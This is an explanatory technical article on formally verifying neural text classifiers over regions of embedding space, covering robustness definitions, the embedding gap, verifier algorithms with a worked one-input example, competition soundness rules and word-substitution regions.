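# Formal Verification of Text Classifiers over Regions of the Embedding Space

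## Text classifiers and the robustness check borrowed from image recognition

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of writing, such as marking an email as spam or not spam, or a film review as favourable or unfavourable. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers fitted to labelled examples. Formal verification of a neural network means proving that it gives a required output for every input in a stated set, usually an infinite one. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, where the set is a small neighbourhood of one picture, and several groups began applying it to text from about 2019. Applying it to text is harder than it looks because people want guarantees about sentences, but the proof covers vectors of numbers.

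### From a sentence to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so a sentence s must first be converted into a vector E(s) of fixed length m. This is done by an encoder, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. The vector is the sentence's embedding, and the set ℝᵐ of all vectors of that length is the embedding space. Ideally, sentences that mean nearly the same thing have embeddings that are close together. Nobody can define sameness of meaning precisely enough to guarantee this, so encoders learn an approximation from data.

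Much of the work on whole sentences uses the encoder Sentence-BERT, which is built on BERT, a language model that produces a separate vector for each word. A pooling layer merges these into one vector for the sentence, and the developers trained the combined model further on pairs of sentences. The version discussed here outputs 384 numbers. Later experiments reduce these to 30 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the embeddings vary most.

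A second and much smaller network, N, takes the embedding and computes one score per class. The class with the highest score is the label. In the most detailed study of the subject, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, used a network with one layer of 128 units and two outputs:

N(v) = W₂ · max(0, W₁v + b₁) + b₂

Here v is the compressed embedding, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are vectors, and the maximum replaces every negative number with zero. The matrices and vectors contain roughly 4,200 adjustable numbers in total. Although the network is small, it correctly labelled 93.6 and 94.5 per cent of the test sentences in the study's two datasets.

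The complete system is N∘E, which labels a user's text s by computing N(E(s)). Ideally a proof would cover both N and E. But the base version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, and *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best verifier of the time could handle at most a few hundred thousand nodes. *ANTONIO* therefore verifies only N. Most results in this field do the same, so somebody has to choose the set of vectors that the proof takes as input.

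### The robustness property

For images the choice has a standard answer. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a vector of 784 brightness values. In the 2010s researchers found that they could change those values by amounts too small to see and make an accurate classifier give the wrong label. The natural demand on a classifier was that this should not happen. Take a picture x₀ and a small number ε. The network is robust at x₀ if

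for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, N gives x the same label as x₀.

The double bars stand for a distance, and the ε-ball around x₀ is the set of all x that satisfy the inequality. Its shape depends on how one measures distance. Straight-line distance gives a round ball. The usual choice, the largest difference in any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), gives a cube with sides of length 2ε, called an ε-cube. For example, the cube around the point (0.2, 0.7) with ε = 0.05 contains every point whose first coordinate lies between 0.15 and 0.25 and whose second lies between 0.65 and 0.75.

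A box, or hyper-rectangle, has a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ in each coordinate i, and it contains all points x with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i. Every ε-cube is a box, but a box can have sides of different lengths and need not be centred on a data point. The annual competition for neural network verifiers uses general boxes for text. In its text benchmark, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the task is to prove that every point of a given box in a 30-dimensional embedding space gets the positive label.

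"Robustness" refers to several properties that place different requirements on the output. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) separates standard robustness, which limits how far the output scores may move, from classification robustness, which requires the true label throughout the region. The difference matters when the network misclassifies x₀, because a proof that the label never changes near x₀ would then show that the network is wrong at every point nearby. Verification work on text usually fixes the required label in advance, based on the class of the sentences that the region is meant to contain.

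### Testing and proving

People usually test a classifier by running it on examples with known labels and counting the errors. Hired attackers and programs that search for bad inputs make the test harder, but they still try a finite number of inputs. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about guardrail classifiers, the filters that screen harmful requests to a chatbot. An unsuccessful attack campaign against one rules out only the attacks that were tried.

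A region contains infinitely many points, so sampling cannot establish how the network classifies all of them. A verifier instead analyzes the network's formula, and a successful run proves the label for the whole region. Casadio and colleagues call the percentage of regions for which this succeeds verifiability, and consider it alongside accuracy, which is measured only on the finite list of sentences in a dataset. The proof does not cover points outside the regions, so how useful it is depends on what the regions contain.

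### Why the check fits images and not sentences

Almost every vector near an image also represents an image. Stored images use whole-number brightness levels, so they too are separate points, but any vector between them rounds to an image that looks the same. A proof over an ε-cube around an image therefore covers an enormous number of images that the network has never processed.

Embeddings have no such rounding. An encoder accepts text only up to some maximum length, so it can produce only finitely many vectors. There are a huge number of them, but they are isolated points that together take up none of the volume of the embedding space. Nearly every point in a cube around E(s) therefore corresponds to no text. If the cube is small, E(s) may be the only embedding in it. The proof then shows only that one sentence gets the right label, which running the classifier once would have shown. Casadio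 and colleagues call this outcome "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless" in *ANTONIO*.

*Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, a 2022 workshop paper by Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, reports verification results for Sentence-BERT embeddings of questions that people might put to a chatbot. The largest ε for which the verifier succeeded was 0.001, compared with an ε of 0.1 that the paper cites for a network trained on pictures of clothing. The closest sentences in the dataset were about 0.05 apart, fifty times the verified ε. The cubes therefore probably contained few other sentences, though this does not prove they were empty, because a dataset is a tiny sample of what people can write and an unlisted misspelling could lie closer.

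The encoder also cannot be run backwards. Most vectors correspond to no sentence, and some correspond to several. For example, changing capital letters to lowercase doesn't change a sentence's Sentence-BERT embedding. An engineer can embed a sentence and check whether it falls inside a region, but cannot list all the sentences that do. This matters most when verification fails. For an image classifier, the verifier's counterexample is a picture that an engineer can look at. Kezins and colleagues found that every box they drew around harmful prompts contained vectors that the classifier would let through, but they could not produce the text of a single corresponding prompt. They could explain the failures only because they still had the text of the prompts used to build the boxes, several of which themselves scored far below the threshold.

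*NLP Verification* calls this difficulty the embedding gap. In the narrow mathematical sense, the gap is that the inverse of E is undefined for some vectors. More broadly, it covers any mismatch that E introduces between positions and meanings, such as placing sentences with different meanings close together. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a user writes, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and a language model rephrases this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrasing drops the question of whether the system is human. If both embeddings fall in one region, a proof that the region gets the label "asks about identity" guarantees that the rephrasing gets the wrong label. A region can therefore fail because it contains the wrong sentences, as well as because it contains too few.

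### "The King is Naked"

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, had already argued that researchers adopted the image version of robustness without asking whether it suited language. They consider word embeddings, where each word has its own vector of d numbers and a text of l words is a vector of l·d numbers. They distinguish two properties. Local continuous robustness, the property used for images, requires one label for the entire ε-ball. Local discrete robustness requires one label only at the points of the ball where each of the l word vectors belongs to an actual word. The continuous property implies the discrete one, but not the reverse.

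Their technical complaint is that inputs no user could ever type can block certification. Suppose a classifier is right about every real word substitution near a sentence but misclassifies a small pocket of vectors among them that correspond to no text. The verifier then can't certify any ball that reaches the pocket. This makes proofs harder to get than they need to be, but it doesn't make them false.

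Two further objections are more serious because they also apply to the discrete property. First, replacing words one at a time never turns "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller", so this kind of robustness does not cover most paraphrases. Second, many embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, so "good" ends up near "bad". A ball around a favourable review can therefore include an unfavourable one, and a training method that enforces one label across the ball trains the classifier to give both reviews the same label.

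To find out whether the robustness property borrowed from image recognition also improves linguistic competence, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small networks on film reviews, some in the ordinary way and some with a method that enforces robustness in ε-cubes. They then tested both on sentences with negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm. The robust networks were mostly no better. For the simplest architecture, accuracy on their mixed-sentiment sentences was 47 per cent with ordinary training and 29 per cent with robust training at ε = 0.001. Convolutional networks were an exception on negation, where robust training raised accuracy from 38 to 50 per cent, but guessing between the two labels would also achieve 50 per cent. The networks had about 40,000 parameters, and a fine-tuned BERT with no robust training scored 79 per cent on the same negation test, so the experiment is better evidence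 of what ε-robustness fails to add than of what classifiers in general can do.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska instead propose semantic robustness. A linguistic rule generates variants of a sentence, and the classifier's average accuracy on the variants must not drop by more than a small tolerance τ. All the variants are real sentences, which avoids the problem of meaningless vectors. However, the check is again a test that averages over a finite sample, so it no longer provides a guarantee over a region.

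### A larger ε is not the remedy

If small cubes are empty, they could be enlarged, but larger regions are harder to verify. Even if verifiers could handle them, an objection from image recognition would still apply. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, pointed out that a classifier trained to ignore all changes up to a given size will also ignore changes that alter the true label.

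Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They took a network with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at ε = 0.4, meaning that for 87 per cent of the test images, a proof guaranteed the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Then they altered digits by hand within that limit, for example turning a 3 into a 5. People read 88 per cent of the altered images as a different digit. The network agreed with people on only 12 per cent of the altered images. The proofs were correct, but they guaranteed the original label even for changes that turned one digit into another.

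A better distance measure would not easily fix the robustness check. A distance is aligned with human judgement if every input is nearer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, since anyone who had the distance could label a new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. In text, "good" and "bad" are near neighbours, so there is little reason to expect that one value of ε will be large enough to include paraphrases and small enough to exclude opposites.

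### Two datasets with something at stake

Later experiments rely mainly on two collections of short English texts. Both concern questions that a chatbot ought to recognise every time.

| Dataset | Original labels | Positive class after merging | Negative class |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | 2,720 positive, 680 ambiguous, 3,400 negative | 3,400 texts: the user may be asking whether the system is human | 3,400 texts |
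| Medical | 1,417 medical queries graded by seriousness, 1,500 non-medical | 1,417 texts: the user is asking a medical question | 1,500 texts |

Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, collected the first dataset so that a dialogue system could tell when to disclose that it is a machine, which some laws require. They wrote a grammar of more than 150 rules for generating phrasings and extended it with about 390 utterances from a survey of 34 people. All the positive examples come from this grammar. Many negatives are deliberately worded like positives, such as "Do you know about robotics?" Some of the distinctions are subtle, with "are you a nice person?" counted as positive, "are you a nice robot?" as ambiguous, and "do you have feelings?" as negative. The standard split is 70 per cent for training and 15 per cent each for validation and testing. Gros and colleagues also gathered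 370 more utterances from new participants. One simple classifier caught 94 per cent of the positives in the regular test set but only 64 per cent of those in the new set, so results on sentences from the grammar may overstate how well a classifier would work with real users.

The medical collection comes from Abercrombie and Rieser's *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI* (2022). They took the titles of questions on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people seek medical advice, and added posts from randomly selected forums. A nurse practitioner graded the queries as non-serious, serious or critical, and crowdworkers labelled a subset for comparison. Serious and critical queries are rare, and their classifier never predicted either grade. It rated a query about being about to faint as non-serious, though the nurse had marked it critical.

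Casadio and colleagues reduced both datasets to two classes. In R-U-A-Robot, they merged the ambiguous utterances with the positive ones, reasoning that a needless disclosure does less harm than a missing one. In the medical data, they merged all grades of seriousness because the higher grades had too few examples. A proof about the merged medical class can therefore show that a system recognises a question as medical, but not that it recognises an emergency.

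### Regions of interest

The sentences in each of the two positive classes share a meaning, whereas the negative classes are "everything else", so a region can be chosen by what it should contain. In the 2022 workshop paper, a region of interest is one chosen because the sentences one cares about should fall inside it, regardless of its size. The simplest candidate is the smallest box containing the embeddings of all positive training sentences. When Casadio and colleagues drew this box for R-U-A-Robot, before merging any labels, it contained 74 per cent of the positive test sentences and 7 per cent of the negative ones.

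The team tried to verify boxes that excluded the known negatives, using several encoders, network depths and training methods. In the full 384 dimensions, the verifier certified none of them. After the team compressed the embeddings to 30 dimensions, it certified two small boxes, but only for networks with special robustness training. One box contained six training sentences and the other three. The sentences in each were practically identical: "who am i chatting with?", the same question without its question mark, and the same question with two letters swapped.

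## How a verifier proves that a whole region gets one label

A verifier takes as input the network's formula, the limits of the region and the required label. The calculation does not involve text, so the method is the same whether the region contains six sentences or none.

### The property as a query

Take a classifier with two classes. Subtract the score of the wrong class from the score of the right one and call the result the margin, y(x). The verifier answers one question:

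is there an x in the region with y(x) ≤ 0?

The verifier checks whether any point x in the region gives a wrong class a score at least as high as the right class's, so a tie counts as a violation. If no such x exists, the right class wins everywhere in the region. If one does, the verifier returns it as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. A classifier with more than two classes has one margin for each wrong class, equal to the right class's score minus that class's score, and all of these margins must stay above zero.

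The tools' terms can confuse newcomers because they refer to the counterexample rather than the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* explains that in the annual competition, "sat" means that a counterexample exists, so the property fails, and "unsat" means that the property holds.

A verifier can also treat the question as a minimisation problem, finding the smallest margin in the region and checking whether it is above zero. A positive lower bound, meaning a number above zero that no margin in the region falls below, is enough for a proof, so the verifier does not need the exact minimum. Much of the theory of verification is about finding a good lower bound with little computation.

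The difficulty comes from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without it, the margin would be a linear function, a·x + c, and its minimum over a box would be easy to find by taking the lower limit of each coordinate with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of each coordinate with a negative one. A ReLU puts a bend in the function. When its input is positive, the ReLU is active and passes the input on unchanged. When its input is negative, it is inactive and outputs zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

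### A network small enough to check by hand

The rest of this section uses a network with one input x, two hidden units p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x + 1), and two scores. The right class scores 3p + 1.5 and the wrong class scores p + q. The margin is therefore

y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1.5,

and the region is every x from −1 to 1. To the left of zero, p is 0 and q is x + 1, so y = 0.5 − x. To the right, p is x, and y = 0.5 + x. The graph is a V with its lowest point at x = 0, where the margin is 0.5. The property holds, with some room to spare. Nobody can draw the same graph for a text classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, so the verifier has to reach the conclusion some other way.

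Many verifiers first try to refute the property, since one counterexample settles the query. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which starts at a point in the region, moves repeatedly in the direction that lowers the margin, and returns to the region whenever a step leaves it. In the example, it ends near x = 0 with a margin of about 0.5, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight for which 200 steps from each of ten random starting points found no error within ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search then found an altered version, within the same limit, that the network classified as a two.

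### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest lower bound comes from pushing a box through the network layer by layer. Write the box as a centre μ and a radius r in each coordinate. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b  and  r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so its output limits are simply the ReLU of its input limits.

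In the example, x lies in [−1, 1] and x + 1 in [0, 2]. After the ReLUs, p lies in [0, 1] and q in [0, 2]. If the verifier bounds the two scores separately, the right score is at least 1.5 and the wrong score at most 3, so the margin is at least −1.5. Gowal and colleagues tighten this bound by merging the last layer with the subtraction, so that the verifier bounds 2p − q + 1.5 directly. The lower bound is then 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5, which is still below zero, so the proof fails.

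The bound fails because it combines p = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with q = 2, which requires x = 1. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each unit but ignores that all the units depend on the same input. In a network with one hidden layer, the input ranges of the hidden units are still exact, and precision is lost only when the next layer combines them. In deeper networks, precision is lost again at each later layer. But the method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues showed that this makes it practical to use during training, where the network can adapt until the bounds become tight.

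### Linear bounds: CROWN and DeepPoly

A better bound keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose the verifier already knows that the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Such a ReLU is called unstable on the region, because it can switch between inactive and active there. Over that range its graph lies between two straight lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

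for any slope λ from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is already a straight line and needs no approximation.

The verifier starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines. A unit that enters with a positive weight gets its lower line, and a unit with a negative weight gets its upper line. What remains is a single linear function a·x + c that lies below the margin throughout the region. Over an ε-cube around x₀ its minimum is

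a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₘ|).

In the example, q is stable: its input x + 1 never goes below zero, so q = x + 1 exactly. Only p needs a lower line, λx. Substituting gives

y ≥ 2λx − (x + 1) + 1.5 = (2λ − 1)x + 0.5,

and the smallest value of the right-hand side on [−1, 1] is 0.5 − |2λ − 1|. With λ = 0 or λ = 1 this is −0.5, no better than intervals. With λ = 1/2 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.5, the true minimum. Any slope strictly between 1/4 and 3/4 gives a proof.

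The choice of slope can decide whether the proof succeeds. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which allows any slope from 0 to 1. Its adaptive rule uses 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always uses u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line. In the example, the adaptive rule gives λ = 1 and the proof fails, while Fast-Lin's rule gives 1/2 and the proof succeeds. Minimising the area doesn't help here because u = |l|, so every slope leaves the same area. On real networks the adaptive rule did better, and Zhang and colleagues certified values of ε up to 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin could. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound. Starting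 from λ = 1 in the example, it would lower the slope, and the proof would succeed once the slope fell below 3/4.

Each unstable ReLU still makes the bounds less precise, because a straight line replaces a bent graph. The limits l and u come from the same approximations in earlier layers, so errors there make later lines looser. For a network of m layers with n units each, the running time grows as m²n³. In practice, Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. They also found bounding lines for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, so the method is not limited to ReLUs.

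*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) develops a similar method from abstract interpretation, a general theory of computing with sets of program states instead of single states. Its system, DeepPoly, stores linear constraints and an interval for each unit. By also splitting hard cases, Singh and colleagues proved robustness to image rotations, which change an image in more complicated ways than shifting each pixel independently.

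### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set by a centre and a list of shared unknowns. Each quantity in the network is written as an expression such as 3 + 2e₁ − e₂, where every e is some number between −1 and 1. The expressions for two units can contain the same e, which preserves their common dependence on the input. Linear layers transform these expressions exactly. An unstable ReLU has to be approximated, usually by adding a new unknown to cover the error.

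In the example, x = e₁ and q = 1 + e₁. For p, the lower line x/2 and the upper line x/2 + 1/2 enclose the ReLU, so p = e₁/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4. Substituting these into the margin gives

y = 2(e₁/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4) − (1 + e₁) + 1.5 = 1 + e₂/2.

The e₁ terms cancel and y lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which is the exact range in this example. In general the method loses precision because it lets e₂ vary independently of x, although the true error depends on x, and because the two enclosing lines must be parallel. The amount of computation grows with the number of unstable ReLUs, since each adds an unknown that the method must track through all later layers.

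*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced the zonotope verifier DeepZ. It verified 97 per cent of cases at ε = 0.1 on an image network with 88,500 hidden units, taking 133 seconds on average. Two current tools, CORA and PyRAT, also use zonotopes.

### SMT solving: Reluplex and Marabou

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) methods decide whether a list of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. They keep the problem exact, whereas the methods so far replace the network with something simpler. Katz and colleagues built the SMT solver Reluplex on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts with values that violate some constraints and fixes the violations one at a time, often causing new ones. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily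 allows pairs of values that violate the ReLU function. It repairs such a pair by changing one of the two values. If the same pair has needed five repairs, the solver splits the problem into one case where the ReLU is active and another where it is inactive.

Between repairs it tightens the limits on the variables, and in the example this alone produces a proof. Assume that a counterexample exists:

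1. The stable unit is q = x + 1, so y ≤ 0 means 2p ≤ x − 0.5.
2. A ReLU output is never negative, so x must be at least 0.5.
3. Then x is positive, the ReLU is active, and p = x.
4. Putting p = x into the inequality gives x ≤ −0.5, which contradicts x ≥ 0.5.

No counterexample exists, and the solver did not have to split any ReLUs. The method loses no precision apart from rounding, but it can be slow. Splitting every ReLU in advance would create 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs, which is more than 10³⁸ for the 128 hidden units of the text classifiers described earlier. Reluplex splits a ReLU only when it must, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

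The test case for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Reluplex proved one property, about the scores for a distant and slower intruder, on 41 networks and timed out on the other four. The proofs took about four and a half days of computing and more than 1.5 million splits.

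Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a new implementation of it with its own linear programming engine, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). It now also computes limits for every unit before the search starts and includes some of the other methods described here. Casadio and colleagues used Marabou in what they describe as the first application of a complete SMT-based verifier to text.

### Mixed-integer programming

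The exact problem can also go to a general-purpose optimiser. A mixed-integer program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU p = ReLU(z) gets a switch δ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

p ≥ 0,  p ≥ z,  p ≤ uδ,  p ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces p = z, and setting δ = 0 forces p = 0. The solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program and gives a lower bound. If the bound is too low, the solver fixes some of the δ variables at 0 or 1 and solves again.

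In the example, the first step is enough. The linear program keeps both p ≥ 0 and p ≥ x, and adding them gives 2p ≥ x. Since y = 2p − x + 0.5, the margin is at least 0.5. CROWN was limited to one slope, while the linear program's solver finds the right combination of the two constraints.

Running time depends mostly on the number of switches. Katz and colleagues ran the commercial solver Gurobi on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu, with a limit of four hours each. It solved three in about a second, apparently without splitting into cases, and timed out on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gowal and colleagues had more success with Gurobi on image networks, using the formulation from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). They allowed Gurobi ten minutes per image, then tried the linear program alone. If neither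 gave an answer, they counted the image as a failure, so their error rates may be too high.

### Branch and bound

The most successful current verifiers combine fast, loose bounds with splitting. They compute a lower bound for the whole region. If this bound is not positive, they divide the problem in two and bound each part, which is easier because fewer ReLUs are unstable in each part. They drop every part with a positive bound and keep dividing the rest. The proof is complete when no parts are left.

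The verifier can split the example at x = 0. Then p is 0 on the left half and x on the right, and q is x + 1 on both. No unstable ReLU remains, so linear bounds are exact and give 0.5 on each half, whatever slope the verifier would have chosen before the split.

Looser bounds require more splits. Interval arithmetic proves the left half but again gives a bound of −0.5 on the right, because it still combines the smallest p with the largest q. Halving the right side leaves a bound of exactly 0 on [0, 0.5], which does not rule out a tie, so that piece must be split again. Interval arithmetic therefore needs four pieces, compared with two for linear bounds. In a large problem, this difference multiplies at every level of the search.

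A verifier can split either the input region or the ReLUs. Splitting the input region works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. Cutting each coordinate of a 30-dimensional text embedding once would produce more than a billion boxes, so the verifier has to choose its cuts carefully. Splitting a ReLU adds a condition such as "the input of this unit is negative". The verifier α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition, includes these conditions in its linear bounds (the β in its name) and processes many parts in parallel on a graphics processor. It also tightens the bounds with extra inequalities, called cutting planes, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an addition that discards provably safe portions of a part before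 splitting it further. This reduced the total running time on one group of control problems by more than half.

Results from the 2026 competition show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, runs gradient descent, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and does no splitting. It produced 54 proofs on 186 queries about ACAS Xu. Several tools that split, including α,β-CROWN, produced 139 proofs and found counterexamples to the other 47 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Reluplex took days on largely the same properties in 2017.

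### Complete verifiers and timeouts

All of these methods are meant to be sound, meaning they never report a proof of a false property. Interval propagation, CROWN and zonotopes are incomplete if the verifier applies them only once, to the whole region, because they may fail to prove a true property. They return either a proof or "unknown", and "unknown" may mean that the property is false or that the bound was too loose, as in the example. A complete verifier always ends with a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. This is possible for ReLU networks because there are only finitely many combinations of active and inactive units. The network is linear for each fixed combination, so a linear program can settle that case exactly.

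Not all tools that report verification results are sound. Some incomplete verifiers are probabilistic and can give a wrong answer, typically with a probability of 0.01 per cent, as Casadio and colleagues note. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples the region and optimises from the best samples. It reports "unsat" if the outputs it has found appear to rule out a violation, and its own description calls such results unsound.

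Settling a query can take a verifier far more time than anyone has. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen tested six image classifiers whose training was designed to make them provable. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. For one of the six networks, 14 per cent of queries timed out. A timeout leaves open whether the property is true. Verifiability counts only finished proofs, so it depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as on the classifier.

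### Why wide regions are harder

Consider a unit in the first hidden layer with weights w and bias b, and an ε-cube around x₀. The input of the unit ranges over

w·x₀ + b ± ε(|w₁| + … + |wₘ|).

The unit is stable as long as the second term is smaller than the absolute value of w·x₀ + b. The second term grows in proportion to ε, so a wider cube makes more units unstable. Each unstable unit adds an approximation to the bound and a possible split to the search. The lines also become looser for units that were already unstable, because the gap between the lines widens with the range.

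Stretching the example to [−2, 2] shows both effects. The true minimum is still 0.5, but x + 1 now ranges from −1 to 3 and q has become unstable. Its upper line is 0.75x + 1.5, and the bound becomes

y ≥ 2λx − (0.75x + 1.5) + 1.5 = (2λ − 0.75)x.

At x = 0 the right-hand side is 0 for every λ, so no choice of slope can prove the property. The linear program that starts the mixed-integer method cannot prove it either. Splitting at x = 0 still works, with a bound of 0.5 on each side, but a good slope is no longer enough without the split.

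Experiments with ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, support this. The tool rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable ReLUs. Whether the property holds does not change, but the network becomes harder to verify. The difficulty therefore depends partly on how a network computes its function, which is one reason training can help. Verification can also fail on a wider region because the region now contains a point with the wrong label.

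### Real arithmetic and the computer that runs the network

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore compute slightly different scores. If the exact margin at some point is positive but tiny, one program may compute a negative margin.

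Rounding also affects the verifier. Exact arithmetic would have slowed Reluplex by at least a factor of ten, so Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point numbers. After every 5,000 steps of the simplex method, the program measured its accumulated error, and if this exceeded one millionth, it recomputed its equations from the original ones. They say this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. A stricter approach rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the exact one. DeepZ is sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic, and PyRAT's developers claim the same for their tool when it runs on an ordinary processor.

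The judges of the annual competition have to decide which tool is right when one reports a proof and another reports a counterexample. In earlier editions they accepted counterexamples that violated the query's conditions by no more than a fixed tolerance, which in effect changed the query. Suppose the query is whether y in the example can reach 1.50005 for x in [−1, 1]. It cannot, because the maximum is 1.5, but y is exactly 1.50005 at x = 1.00005, just outside the region. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the judges would have had to accept that point as a counterexample, even though a tool that reported a proof would have been correct.

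The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 now require a counterexample to lie inside the region with no tolerance, and they compute its output themselves with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output also violates the property with no tolerance, the counterexample is correct and counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the result no longer counts against the other tools. The organisers acknowledge that their reference program rounds too. Extremely close to the boundary, the verdict may depend on that rounding, and fixing the version makes the verdict repeatable without removing this dependence.

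Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network, but the competition's organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already knew the answer. To help catch false proofs, the benchmark SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where gradient descent is unlikely to find them. Even α,β-CROWN was penalised on one of the benchmark's 60 queries. The organisers eventually want to require every "unsat" answer to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

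## Regions built from word substitutions and edits

Researchers can ensure that a region contains other sentences by choosing those sentences before drawing the region. They list the words that may replace each word of a text, then draw a region that encloses every text the lists allow. Two groups published this method in 2019 for classifiers that read a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or character.

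### How boxes cover millions of sentences

Suppose a sentence has ten words and each word has four permitted substitutes. Each position then has five options, including the original word, so the lists define 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sentences. Longer texts can have far too many variants to run a classifier on all of them. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ variants per review, and a maximum of 10²⁷¹, for IMDB, a standard dataset of favourable and unfavourable film reviews.

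A verifier can cover them all at once with one box per position. Let φ(w) be the vector for the word w, and let Sᵢ be the set of words permitted at position i. In each coordinate j, the box runs from the smallest to the largest value among the permitted words:

lᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ  and  uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ,  over all w in Sᵢ.

For example, suppose word vectors have two coordinates, with "good" at (0.2, 0.7), "fine" at (0.3, 0.5) and "decent" at (0.1, 0.6). The box then runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 0.7 in the second.

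Every permitted ten-word sentence has one point in each of its ten boxes. The ten boxes combine into a single box with ten times as many coordinates as a word vector, which a verifier can process like any other box. Building it requires only 50 word vectors, although it covers nearly ten million sentences. Most points inside it correspond to no text, as in an ε-cube, but here a successful proof covers a known set of sentences.

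### The first certified models

Jia and colleagues took their lists of substitutes from an earlier attack on text classifiers by Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues. A word's substitutes are its eight nearest neighbours, within a distance limit, in a set of word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart. A language model then removes substitutes that make the text too improbable. The attack could replace the same word several times, so the word's meaning could drift far from the original, but Jia and colleagues allowed each word to change only once.

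Without that restriction, following neighbours of neighbours put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". This also ruled out the simple defence of giving all neighbouring words the same vector.

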